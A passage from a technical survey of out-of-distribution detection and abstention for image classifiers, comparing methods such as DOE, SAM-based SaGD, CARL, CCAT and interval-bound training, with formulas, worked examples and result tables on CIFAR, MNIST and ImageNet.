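Ordinary ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as RODEO's generated outliers on CIFAR-10, and slightly better under attack on CIFAR-100, at 64.5% against 61.3%. RODEO's large advantage was on digits, clothing and medical scans, for which web photographs are poor outliers. The generator is probably unnecessary for a classifier trained on everyday photographs, but there is good reason to try it for CT scans.

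However, the one-class tests may overstate how well RODEO works. The words closest to "seven" are likely to include other numbers, and the words closest to "cat" are likely to include "dog", so the generator may generate images of the same classes that appear in the test. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were valid and CIFAR-100 was OOD, RODEO's AUROC under attack was 37.8%, about the same as ATD's 37.1%. RODEO also did poorly on photographs of industrial defects, with an AUROC of 14.9% under a much smaller attack of 2/255.

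Dream-OOD's low scores show that a powerful image generator isn't enough. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes Dream-OOD as sampling unlikely regions of a text-linked space and turning the samples into realistic images. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute its weakness to a bias towards the kinds of image its diffusion model was trained on. Its outliers for CT scans may therefore not look like CT scans.

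*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies generated outliers to street scenes, where a single photograph can contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gets suggestions for outliers from a language model that also accepts images. When the model was given valid images, its suggestions were too similar to them, which helped with similar OOD inputs but failed for very different ones. For those, the method starts from text alone. The model suggests outliers, an image generator draws them, and the model uses the drawings to refine its suggestions.

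## What does perturbing the network's parameters add?

Methods for generating outliers need a tool such as an image generator, a distribution fitted to features or a recipe for blending. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces distribution-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE), which needs no such tool. DOE trains on ordinary outlier images but changes the network's weights before computing the loss on them. It relies on the observation that changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the data.

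### How a change of weights acts like a change of data

Take a network with a single linear layer, which turns an input x into Wx. If its weights change from W to W(I + αA), where I is the identity matrix, A is any square matrix and α is a small number, then

W(I + αA)x = W(x + αAx)

The changed network gives x the same output that the original network gives to x + αAx.

For example, let W have the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), let A have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let α = 0.1. For an outlier x = (2, 1), the original output is (1, 3). The changed weights have the rows (1.1, −0.9) and (1.1, 1.3), and they give (1.3, 3.5). The original weights give the same output for the input (2.4, 1.1), which is x + αAx. Training the changed network on (2, 1) therefore has much the same effect as training the original network on the outlier (2.4, 1.1), without anyone having to create that second outlier.

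An adversarial search on inputs perturbs each image separately, but one matrix A shifts all outliers at once, each by a different amount. For example, the same A shifts the outlier (2, 1) by (0.4, 0.1) and the outlier (1, 3) by (0.7, 0.3).

In practice, DOE adds a matrix αP to the weights W. This has the same effect as changing the input, for every input x, if P = WA for some matrix A. When W has an inverse, A = W⁻¹P always works. When W has no inverse, such an A may not exist. For example, if both rows of W are (1, 1), the two outputs are equal for every input. Changing the weights so that the rows differ can make the outputs differ, which no change of input can do.

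Wang and colleagues extend the result to deep ReLU networks. Their theorem states that changing every layer's weights from W to W(I + αA) is equivalent to transforming the inputs, and that the transformed inputs follow a different distribution, if all eigenvalues of every A are positive and every weight matrix is invertible. The proof moves the change down the network one layer at a time. A change A above a layer with weights W becomes the change W⁻¹AW below it, which has the same eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues are positive, the transformation stretches volumes, so the data end up more spread out. In the example above, areas grow by 21%.

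The invertibility condition is very strong. An invertible matrix is square, so every layer would need as many outputs as inputs, but a CIFAR-10 classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and returns ten. The step through the ReLU is also exact in general only where every unit is active. Even where the theorem holds, the transformed outliers might not resemble the OOD inputs the network will meet, and some might even deserve a label, though Wang and colleagues assume that they remain OOD. The theorem therefore explains the idea behind DOE, but the case for using DOE has to come from experiments.

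### Searching for the worst change

Most changes to the weights produce outliers that the network already handles well. DOE looks for a harmful change, and it measures harm by the worst OOD regret:

WOR(h) = max over D of [ L(h; D) − min over h′ of L(h′; D) ]

Here h is the network, D ranges over OOD distributions, and L is the outlier-exposure loss. The regret is the loss that a better network could have avoided. Wang and colleagues prefer it to the plain loss because some inputs may be hard for any network, and training on those would be wasted.

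For this loss, however, exact regret and plain loss are highest for the same distributions. A network whose last layer is all zeros gives every label the same probability on any input, so the lowest achievable loss is log K for every D. Regret is therefore the plain loss minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change where the maximum lies. DOE still performed better with regret than with plain loss, with an FPR95 of 25.7% against 30.3% on CIFAR-100. That difference must come from how DOE estimates regret or from chance variation between runs.

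To make the estimate, DOE multiplies all the logits by a number s and computes how fast the loss changes at s = 1. For a single outlier, this slope is

Σₖ pₖzₖ − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

which is the average logit weighted by the output probabilities, minus the plain average. The shoe with the logits 0, 1 and 4 has a slope of 3.79 − 1.67 = 2.12. If all three logits were equal, the slope would be zero, because the output would already be uniform. DOE uses the square of the slope for the whole batch as its estimate of regret.

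One training step looks like this:

```
input: valid images x with labels y, outliers x'
       weights W, running average P_avg (initially 0)

if the warm-up is over:
    R(P)  ← estimated regret on x' with weights W + αP
    P     ← gradient of R at P = 0, scaled to satisfy the size limit
    P_avg ← (1 − β)·P_avg + β·P

L ← label loss on x with weights W
    + λ·outlier loss on x' with weights W + α·P_avg
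change W one step in the direction that lowers L
```

The method uses a running average because a single batch gives only a noisy estimate of the worst direction. It computes the ordinary loss on valid images at the unperturbed weights, since it assumes that only the OOD inputs will differ between training and use.

The CIFAR experiments ran DOE on a trained classifier for ten epochs, with plain outlier exposure for the first five as a warm-up. The number of gradient steps per search made little difference, as FPR95 on CIFAR-100 stayed between 24.5% and 26.8% for one to ten steps. The size of the parameter change, set by α, mattered far more. FPR95 was 53.2% with α fixed at 0.1, worse than outlier exposure, and 27.3% with α fixed at 0.01. Drawing α at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 gave the best of these results, 25.2%. Changing the whole network also worked better than changing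 only one of its three blocks, which raised FPR95 to between 32.5% and 35.8%.

### How much of the improvement comes from the weights?

The headline results are large. With CIFAR-100 as the valid set, FPR95 fell from 45.68% with outlier exposure to 25.38% with DOE, averaged over five OOD test sets. On ImageNet, which has about a thousand classes, it fell from 73.80% to 59.83%. But these comparisons change two things at once. The outlier-exposure networks abstained when their largest probability was low, and the DOE networks abstained when their largest logit was low. Wang and colleagues also report every combination, in per cent:

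| Valid images | Training | FPR95, largest probability | FPR95, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 12.41 | 11.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | DOE | 7.83 | 5.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 45.68 | 35.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | DOE | 30.50 | 25.38 |
| ImageNet | Outlier exposure | 73.80 | 71.25 |
| ImageNet | DOE | 65.20 | 59.83 |

On CIFAR-100, almost half of the headline gain comes from switching to the largest logit, which lowers FPR95 by 9.7 points without any change to the training. The test of different warm-up lengths is consistent with this. When the warm-up took up all ten epochs, the DOE step never ran, and FPR95 was 35.3%, about the same as for outlier exposure with the largest logit.

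DOE still outperforms outlier exposure in every comparison that uses the same score for both methods. However, the CIFAR-100 figure of 25.38% came from a fairly lucky run. Over five runs, FPR95 averaged 45.0% for outlier exposure and 29.3% for DOE.

DOE also helped with OOD images that look much like the valid ones. With CIFAR-10 as the valid set and CIFAR-100 as OOD, DOE's FPR95 was 41.6%, compared with 53.6% for outlier exposure. AUROC rose only from 90.4% to 91.9%.

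To find out whether the search itself is necessary, Wang and colleagues replaced it with simpler changes. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| What training does to the outliers or weights | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (outlier exposure) | 45.68 |
| Gives difficult outliers more weight (χ² method) | 46.93 |
| Perturbs outlier images adversarially | 45.24 |
| Adds the same number to every weight | 38.30 |
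| Adds Gaussian noise to the weights | 32.78 |
| Adds uniform noise to the weights | 32.50 |
| Searches for the worst weights (DOE) | 25.38 |

Random weight noise appears to account for about two thirds of the gain, but the true share is uncertain because the paper doesn't state which score it used for the noise experiments. If it used the largest logit, the noise lowered FPR95 from 35.95% to 32.50%, about a third of DOE's gain with that score. If it used the largest probability, the noise lowered FPR95 from 45.68% to 32.50%, nearly nine tenths of DOE's gain. In either case, random noise helps and the search improves the result further.

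Adversarial changes to the images did not help here, but this test used only unperturbed images. The paper never tests DOE on perturbed inputs, so DOE can't be compared with ATOM, ALOE or HALO under attack.

A short calculation shows both why one might hope for some protection and why it isn't assured. If an attacker adds δ to an input x, the first layer's output is

W(x + δ) = ( W + Wδxᵀ/|x|² )x

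so every attack on a single input is equivalent to a change in the first layer's weights, of size |Wδ|/|x|. A network that gave uniform outputs on outliers after any weight change of that size would also withstand the attack. DOE, however, searches for one change that is bad for the whole batch on average, and it takes a single step to find it. An attacker can look for a different change for each image.

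The search also has no limit on how far it may move the outliers. In a later version, Wang, Han and colleagues, in *W-DOE*, identify this as the reason DOE's training is relatively unstable. They subtract a penalty from the quantity that the search maximises:

estimated regret − γ·|φ(x′; W) − φ(x′; W + αP)|²

Here φ is the list of features just before the last layer. A change to the weights now has to raise the regret without moving the features too far. The method improved FPR95 over outlier exposure by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.3 on CIFAR-100, close to DOE's 7.3 and 20.3. On ImageNet it improved FPR95 by 24.6 points, compared with 14.0 for DOE.

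### Sharpness-aware training

DOE changes the weights only for the outlier loss. An older method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), does so for the ordinary training loss:

min over W of max over |P| ≤ ρ of L(W + P)

As *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) describes it, SAM first finds the weight change of length at most ρ that raises the loss most, and then lowers the loss of the changed network. For small ρ, this worst change is approximately ρ∇L/|∇L|, a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Each input has its own worst change, but finding them separately takes a lot of computation, so SAM, like DOE, uses one change for the whole batch.

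The aim is to find weights around which the loss is flat. Suppose two values of a single weight both give zero loss. Near the first, the loss is 50 times the squared distance from that value, and near the second, it equals the squared distance. Within ρ = 0.1 of each value, the worst losses are 0.5 and 0.01, so SAM's objective is much lower at the second, flatter minimum.

Networks at flat minima tend to be more accurate on new data, and *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) finds that SAM also improves accuracy when the test distribution differs from the training one. This is a different goal from abstention, because a digit classifier that correctly labels a 7 drawn in an unfamiliar style may still fail to reject a picture of a shoe.

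### Perturbing weights and inputs together

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) uses SAM for abstention. Its method, SaGD, trains on adversarially perturbed valid images and needs no outliers. It arranges the images' features in two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, so that images of the same class lie close together. At test time, the classifier abstains if an input's features are far from their k-th nearest neighbour among the training images' features.

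The reason for adding a weight step is that adversarial training tends to make the loss surface rugged. A small change in the weights can then raise the loss sharply, and training struggles to settle. SaGD therefore takes three steps for each batch:

1. Perturb the valid images by up to 8/255 with an attack called Jitter, which pushes the network's output away from the correct label.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss on these perturbed images most. SaGD uses a version of SAM adapted to curved spaces for this.
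3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the moved weights and use it to update the network.

Li and colleagues tested the network without an attack and under five attacks, each limited to 8/255 and ten steps, and averaged the six results. With CIFAR-10 as the valid set, SaGD's average FPR95 was 27.7%, compared with 42.6% for ATD and 56.1% for ATOM, although both ATD and ATOM train on outliers. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 49.9% for SaGD, 67.6% for ATD and 76.8% for ATOM.

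The authors also trained CIFAR-10 networks without some of the components, keeping the two curved spaces in each case:

| Adversarial inputs in training | Weight step | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 69.08 | 79.49 |
| no | yes | 73.35 | 80.37 |
| yes | no | 32.35 | 94.48 |
| yes | yes | 27.68 | 94.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from perturbing the inputs. Also perturbing the weights lowers FPR95 by another 4.7 points but barely changes AUROC. Without adversarial inputs, weight perturbation makes FPR95 worse. This fits the paper's explanation that weight perturbation repairs a problem created by adversarial training. It is also a reason not to expect weight perturbation alone to protect a network from input attacks.

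The benefit of the weight step depends on the rest of the method. With only the spherical space, the step had a larger effect, lowering average FPR95 from 57.5% to 47.9%. It improved results under all five attacks but raised FPR95 on unperturbed images from 35.2% to 44.7%.

The benefit of adversarial inputs depends on the attack used to make them. When Li and colleagues kept the weight perturbation but perturbed the training images with PGD instead of Jitter, average FPR95 rose to 78.7%. Jitter shrinks its perturbation once it has changed the predicted label, so the training images stay closer to their class, which may explain part of the difference.

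The comparison with ATD and ATOM also has a serious weakness. The attacks are designed to change the classifier's label, but SaGD abstains based on distances between features, which these attacks may leave almost unchanged. Some of the results suggest that this happened. On CIFAR-10, SaGD's FPR95 was 22.3% under one of the five attacks and 22.5% with no attack. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly lower under PGD than with no attack. Li and colleagues also tried stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, which raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 32.2%, but these are also designed to change labels.

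ATD averaged an AUROC of 48.9% under HALO's combined attack, which targeted the abstention score itself, and 79.6% under PGD in the SaGD experiments. The studies used different training data and test sets, so the attack may not be the only cause of the gap. Even so, SaGD's figures shouldn't be compared with HALO's until someone attacks SaGD's distance score directly.

### Perturbing the weights of a finished network

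Weight changes can also be used to test whether an input is unfamiliar, rather than to train the network. Slightly different versions of a network should agree on an input it has learned well, and are more likely to differ on an unfamiliar one. Deep ensembles use the same principle but train several networks from scratch, which takes more time and memory.

Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, make the versions from one trained network. They leave each weight μ as it is and learn how far it may vary, σ. A new version of the network then has the weights μ + σ·e, where e is random Gaussian noise. They choose σ to minimise

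E[ −log p_y(x) ] + π₁s² − π₂ log σ

The first term is the label loss of the perturbed networks, and s² is the variance of output probabilities across them. Minimising both pushes σ down. The last term prevents σ from shrinking to zero, which would make all the networks identical. Training uses only valid images.

At test time, the method runs two or more versions and computes their agreement:

M = 1 / Σₖ(vₖ/mₖ) + 1 / H

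Here mₖ and vₖ are the mean and variance of the probability of label k across versions, and H is the entropy of the mean probabilities. The classifier abstains when M is low.

Suppose two versions of a classifier for three digits give a clean 7 the probabilities (0.01, 0.02, 0.97) and (0.01, 0.03, 0.96), so M is about 980. For a shoe, they give (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) and (0.05, 0.60, 0.35), so M is about 4, even though the first version alone is 90% confident that the shoe is a 7.

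With two versions, FPR95 for a digit classifier on Fashion-MNIST was 12.5%, compared with 27.5% for plain confidence and 36.9% for an ensemble of two separately trained networks. The method may have mainly made up for a weak starting network, since Hein and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier reached 12.1% on the same pair of datasets with plain confidence.

The gains were smaller on harder tests. With CIFAR-10 as the valid set and CIFAR-100 as OOD, trust intervals lowered FPR95 by 1.5 to 6.4 points for three network designs, but FPR95 never fell below 64%. The best result was for a house-number classifier tested on Gaussian noise, where FPR95 dropped from 20.0% to 1.6%. When the same classifier was tested on handwritten Bangla digits, FPR95 rose from 49% to 51%.

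Learning a separate σ for each weight was important. When Singh and Mishra added standard Gaussian noise to all the weights of the digit network, its accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Much weaker noise preserved accuracy, but FPR95 was about 55%. Random weight noise was useful in the DOE experiments because the network could adapt to it while training on outliers, whereas a finished network can't adapt.

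*WeiPer* (2024) perturbs only the weights that project features onto the classes. Another approach is to search for classifiers that fit the training data but disagree on a test input. This comes closer to a guarantee than relying on random perturbations to produce disagreement.

### Averaging weights

If flat regions of the loss surface are desirable, another way to reach one is to average the weights of several networks saved during training. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether this helps with abstention. They started from trainable weight averaging, which learns how much each saved network should contribute:

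W = Σₘ aₘWₘ

Here Wₘ is the m-th saved network and aₘ is its learned coefficient. The coefficients are chosen to lower the label loss on valid images.

Earlier work had linked overconfidence on OOD inputs to the strongest component of a weight matrix, the part with the largest singular value. Ordinary averaging can't weaken this component without weakening the rest of the same saved network. Shinohara and Aizawa therefore give it its own coefficient:

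W = Σₘ aₘWₘ − Σₘ bₘRₘ

where Rₘ contains the strongest component of the last layer of network m and is zero elsewhere. For a single saved network whose last layer has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the strongest component has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the layer becomes (2.4, 0) and (0, 1), so only the strong component shrinks. Training may also choose a negative b and strengthen it, because the label loss alone determines the coefficients.

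They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 without outliers and measured FPR95 (%) with three abstention scores. The Mahalanobis score is the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.

| OOD images | Score | Ordinary fine-tuning | Averaging | Averaging with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Largest probability | 84.2 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
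| House numbers | Energy | 79.7 | 79.8 | 68.3 |
| House numbers | Mahalanobis | 77.2 | 55.2 | 86.3 |
| Textures | Largest probability | 86.2 | 88.5 | 85.6 |
| Textures | Energy | 84.6 | 89.4 | 86.9 |
| Textures | Mahalanobis | 43.9 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| Scenes | Largest probability | 86.2 | 85.3 | 81.6 |
| Scenes | Energy | 84.5 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Scenes | Mahalanobis | 96.0 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Plain averaging had mixed effects. The correction improved on it for all three OOD sets when the score was the largest probability, with or without outlier exposure. On house numbers with outlier exposure, for example, the correction lowered FPR95 from 77.3% to 70.3%. But it made the Mahalanobis score perform much worse on house numbers, where plain averaging had given the best result of any combination in the table. The reason hasn't been established.

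Their plots of the loss surface show that both kinds of averaging reached flatter regions than ordinary fine-tuning. But plain averaging was worse than fine-tuning at rejecting textures with either the largest probability or the energy score, so a flat minimum does not ensure better abstention. The choice of score often mattered more than any change to the weights. With the Mahalanobis score, all three networks accepted 41% to 44% of textures, compared with at least 84% with the other two scores. For scenes, however, the Mahalanobis score was the worst of the three.

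## Can a classifier abstain on attacked inputs instead of classifying them correctly?

In the comparisons of ATOM, ALOE and HALO, an attack counted as successful if it made the classifier abstain on a valid image. Other researchers count the same outcome as a success for the defender, as Roos did when his null-trained networks returned ⊥ on perturbed digits.

Abstaining could be easier than classifying correctly because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that can stop or hand over to a human when it is unsure about an object. Abstaining could also be easier geometrically. Adversarial training aims for the correct label everywhere within ε of each training image, so where two classes lie close together, the boundary has to curve between them. A classifier that may abstain can output ⊥ in the space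 between them.

Laidlaw and Feizi define two kinds of error:

natural error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

adversarial error = P( some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} )

Abstaining on a clean image counts as a natural error. Without that rule, a classifier that always abstained would be perfect.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline is an adversarially trained classifier that abstains on every input within distance γ of its decision boundary. Nobody can compute that distance exactly for a deep network, so the baseline runs PGD on each test input and abstains if PGD finds a different label within γ.

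Its errors follow from the signed margin, which is an input's distance to the boundary if its label is correct, and minus that distance if the label is wrong. Let F(t) be the share of clean inputs with a signed margin below t. Then

natural error = F(γ)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

The second line holds because the classifier accepts a wrong answer only when the attacked input's signed margin is below −γ. Moving an input by ε changes its margin by at most ε, so the clean input's margin was below ε − γ. With ε = 8/255 and γ = 4/255, a correctly classified image with a margin above 4/255 is safe from both errors. Without abstention, it would need a margin of 8/255.

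### Learning where to abstain

Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), from the same paper, trains an abstention class together with the labels and needs no search at test time. Its loss is

−log p_y(x) + λ·ℓ(x′) + η·|G(x)|₁

Here x′ is a perturbed version of x, and G is the gradient of the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit. Penalising G makes this gap change slowly with the input. There are two versions of ℓ:

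ℓ = −log( p_y(x′) + p_⊥(x′) ) or ℓ = log p_y(x′) · log p_⊥(x′)

Suppose a perturbed image gets p_y = 0.1 and p_⊥ = 0.8. Ordinary adversarial training would give it a loss of 2.30, but the two CARL losses are 0.11 and 0.51.

Searching for the x′ with the highest ℓ often failed because the gradients were too uninformative to guide the search. CARL instead searches for an x′ that raises the largest wrong logit relative to both the correct logit and the ⊥ logit. A network trained against one version of this search tended to be vulnerable to another, so training switches between versions at random.

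These are results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, in per cent. The CARL rows use the product loss:

| Method | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, γ = 0 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Baseline, γ = 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Baseline, γ = 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 49.3 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
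| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

Abstention can reduce adversarial error from about 50% to 12%, but the classifier then also abstains on nearly half of the clean images. On CIFAR-10, CARL is only slightly better than the baseline, although it was tested against six attacks and the baseline against only one. Its clearest advantage there is that it misclassifies fewer clean images. On MNIST, it more than halved the baseline's adversarial error at the same natural error.

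The three CARL networks in the table also abstained on at least 99.9% of pure noise images, although training included no noise. But another CARL network, which abstained on only 3.7% of clean images, accepted all of the noise.

### Charging for every abstention

CARL's adversarial error does not penalize abstentions caused by an attacker. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) assigns a fixed loss c to each abstention. In its two-label setting, y is −1 or +1, and the classifier abstains when r(x) ≤ 0 and otherwise predicts the sign of f(x). A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss.

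The penalty c for abstaining has to be between 0 and 1/2. If c were 0, the classifier could avoid any penalty by always abstaining, and if c were above 1/2, a coin toss would have a lower expected penalty than abstaining. With c = 0.2, the classifier should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 20%.

Because this cost changes in jumps, gradients can't reduce it. ATRO trains on a convex substitute:

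max over |δ| ≤ ε of max( 1 + (a/2)·(r − y·f), c·(1 − b·r), 0 )

Both f and r are evaluated at x + δ, and a and b are positive constants. The first term lowers r when the evidence for the correct label is weak, and the second raises r to prevent unnecessary abstentions.

Lowering the substitute loss may not lower the target loss. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, prove that for linear classifiers, no convex loss is calibrated to a closely related target loss, so nearly minimizing a convex loss doesn't guarantee nearly minimizing that target. Their classifier abstains when |f(x)| is small, whereas ATRO uses a separate function r, so the theorem raises doubts about ATRO's loss but doesn't directly refute it.

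### Confidence that fades as the perturbation grows

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), use an ordinary confidence threshold and no abstention class. They train the network on perturbed images with the target

λ·(correct label) + (1 − λ)·(uniform output), where λ = (1 − |δ|/ε)¹⁰

and |δ| is the largest change to any pixel. MixOE grades its targets in a similar way, by how much of the valid image remains in a blend. With ten labels, the target confidence is 0.41 at a tenth of the limit and 0.10, or practically uniform, at half of it. The search maximises the confidence in any wrong label, and half of each batch stays unperturbed.

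The aim is for the flat output to continue beyond the perturbations used in training. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images. The first three columns of results give the error rate among accepted images under attack, in per cent. The last gives the share of images accepted when an attack starts from random noise and maximises confidence:

| Valid images | Training | Pixel limit used in training | Larger pixel limit | l2 limit | Noise accepted |
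|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 1.7 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 7.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | Adversarial training | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 86.3 |
| House numbers | CCAT | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 0.0 |

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) handles unfamiliar attacks much better than standard adversarial training, and it rejects perturbed noise without having trained on noise. But it does no better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when attacks are limited in how much they can change each pixel. It is also hard to attack reliably. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the most successful single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, but 84 runs together produced 39.1%, so further runs might find still more errors.

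If a classifier has low confidence on slightly perturbed images, an attacker can make it abstain by slightly changing an image it would otherwise accept. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT on MNIST and found that it rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. But for 99.30% of the test digits, it rejected at least one version perturbed by 0.02 or less. This is unsurprising because, with the MNIST settings of Stutz and colleagues, a perturbation of 0.02 lowers the target confidence used in training to 0.55.

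### Rejecting likely errors instead of all attacked inputs

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classify more than half of attacked images correctly, so rejecting every attacked image would discard many correct answers. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore try to reject inputs the network is likely to misclassify, whether or not they were attacked.

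One approach starts from the "true confidence", the probability p_y that the network gives to the correct label. When the network's largest probability is above 1/2, the true confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, because it is above 1/2 for right answers and below 1/2 for wrong ones. But computing it requires the correct label.

The method estimates it with a "rectified confidence":

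R(x) = A(x) · maxₖ pₖ(x)

A small extra network computes A, a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the classifier's confidence, which is its highest predicted probability, by A gives R. Training on attacked images moves R towards the true confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A should therefore be 1 when the classifier's answer is right and smaller when it is wrong.

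The estimate A doesn't have to be exact. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the largest probability exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above 1/2 for right answers and below 1/2 for wrong ones. For example, with ξ = 0.5 and a largest probability of 0.7, R is at least 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 for a right answer. For a wrong one, the true confidence is at most 0.3, so R is at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. As A becomes less accurate, the required probability rises toward 1 and fewer inputs qualify. The guarantee also fails on any input where an attacker can push A's error above ξ/2.

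A good estimate of the true confidence could greatly improve accuracy on the images a classifier accepts. An adversarially trained network classified 53.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Rejecting images below a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers raised accuracy on the accepted images to 57.2%. Using the true confidence instead would have raised it to 88.8%.

Adversarial training can make confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions. Several produced networks that were more accurate under attack but worse at ranking errors as more uncertain than correct answers. A confidence threshold therefore catches fewer of the mistakes these networks still make. Reporting only accuracy under attack hides this problem. *Learning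 to Verify* (2026) instead describes judging a model by both the quality of its answers and the share of inputs it answers.

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). The network gives each label k an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0, and the probabilities are

pₖ = αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ, where αₖ = eₖ + 1

With three labels, the evidence (0, 0, 17) gives the probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. With no evidence for any label, each label has a probability of one third. The classifier abstains when the entropy of the probabilities is high. The adversarial search looks for the perturbation that changes log α most, and training penalises this change as well as errors on clean images.

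On CIFAR-10, EV-AT achieved a better combination of accuracy and error ranking than earlier methods, averaged over clean and attacked images. The total amount of evidence doesn't directly affect the decision to abstain. For example, α = (1, 1, 18) and α = (2, 2, 36) give the same probabilities and hence the same entropy.

### Abstention classes with a guarantee

The error rates reported so far come from attacks, which can miss the worst perturbation. Interval bound propagation covers all perturbations within the limit. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. For example, if two values inside the network, u and v, lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3, then u − v lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The ranges are often too wide, because the method ignores that the same pixels may affect both u and v.

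Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, use these ranges to train networks with M abstention classes. An image is verified if no allowed perturbation can make a wrong label score higher than both the correct label and all abstention classes. The training loss is

L = L_robust + λ₁·L_abstain + λ₂·L_clean

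L_abstain = E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of min( −log p_y, −log p_⊥₁, …, −log p_⊥M ) ]

L_robust is the usual adversarial loss for the correct label, and L_clean is the loss on unperturbed images. The ranges give upper bounds on L_robust and L_abstain, and training lowers these bounds.

A one-dimensional example shows why several abstention classes can help. Valid inputs cluster around 0 and attacked ones around −10 and 10. A linear classifier with one abstention class can cut off only one side and gets 34% of inputs wrong. With two, it can cut off both sides, and the error falls below 10%.

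But training can also get stuck with both classes on the same side. For this reason, ten abstention classes did worse than one in a small CIFAR-10 network. The training objective therefore penalises abstention classes that contribute too little.

With deeper networks on CIFAR-10, interval bounds gave these errors, in per cent:

| ε | Abstention classes | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
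| 8/255 | None | 50.5 | 68.4 |
| 8/255 | One | 55.6 | 63.6 |
| 8/255 | Several | 56.7 | 61.5 |
| 16/255 | None | 69.0 | 78.1 |
| 16/255 | One | 66.4 | 67.9 |
| 16/255 | Several | 66.3 | 64.6 |

Using several abstention classes instead of one lowered verified error by two to three points. The gap between one class and none is larger, partly because of how errors are counted. Abstaining on a clean image counts toward the standard error but not the verified error, so the verified error in the last row can be lower than the standard error.

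A tighter verification method lowered the verified error at 8/255 to 57.6%, but the paper also reports that PGD succeeded on 60.3% of images at the same limit. The two figures can't both be right for the same network and definition of error, so there is reason for some caution about the 57.6%.

### When abstention is necessary

Whether abstention helps in principle depends on what the attacker can do. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an image's internal features any distance, but only within a randomly chosen subspace. This models networks in which a tiny change to the image causes a huge change in the features.

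Any classifier that always answers is provably vulnerable to an attack that moves an example in a random direction. For at least one class, the attack succeeds on almost every example with a probability of nearly 1/2. The proof uses a very large ball around the data. The classifier labels every point in the ball, so at least one label covers no more than half of it. Because the ball is so large, re-centring it on an example with that label barely changes its contents, so a random point in it has a different label about half the time. A random direction from the example is therefore about as likely to lead to a wrong label.

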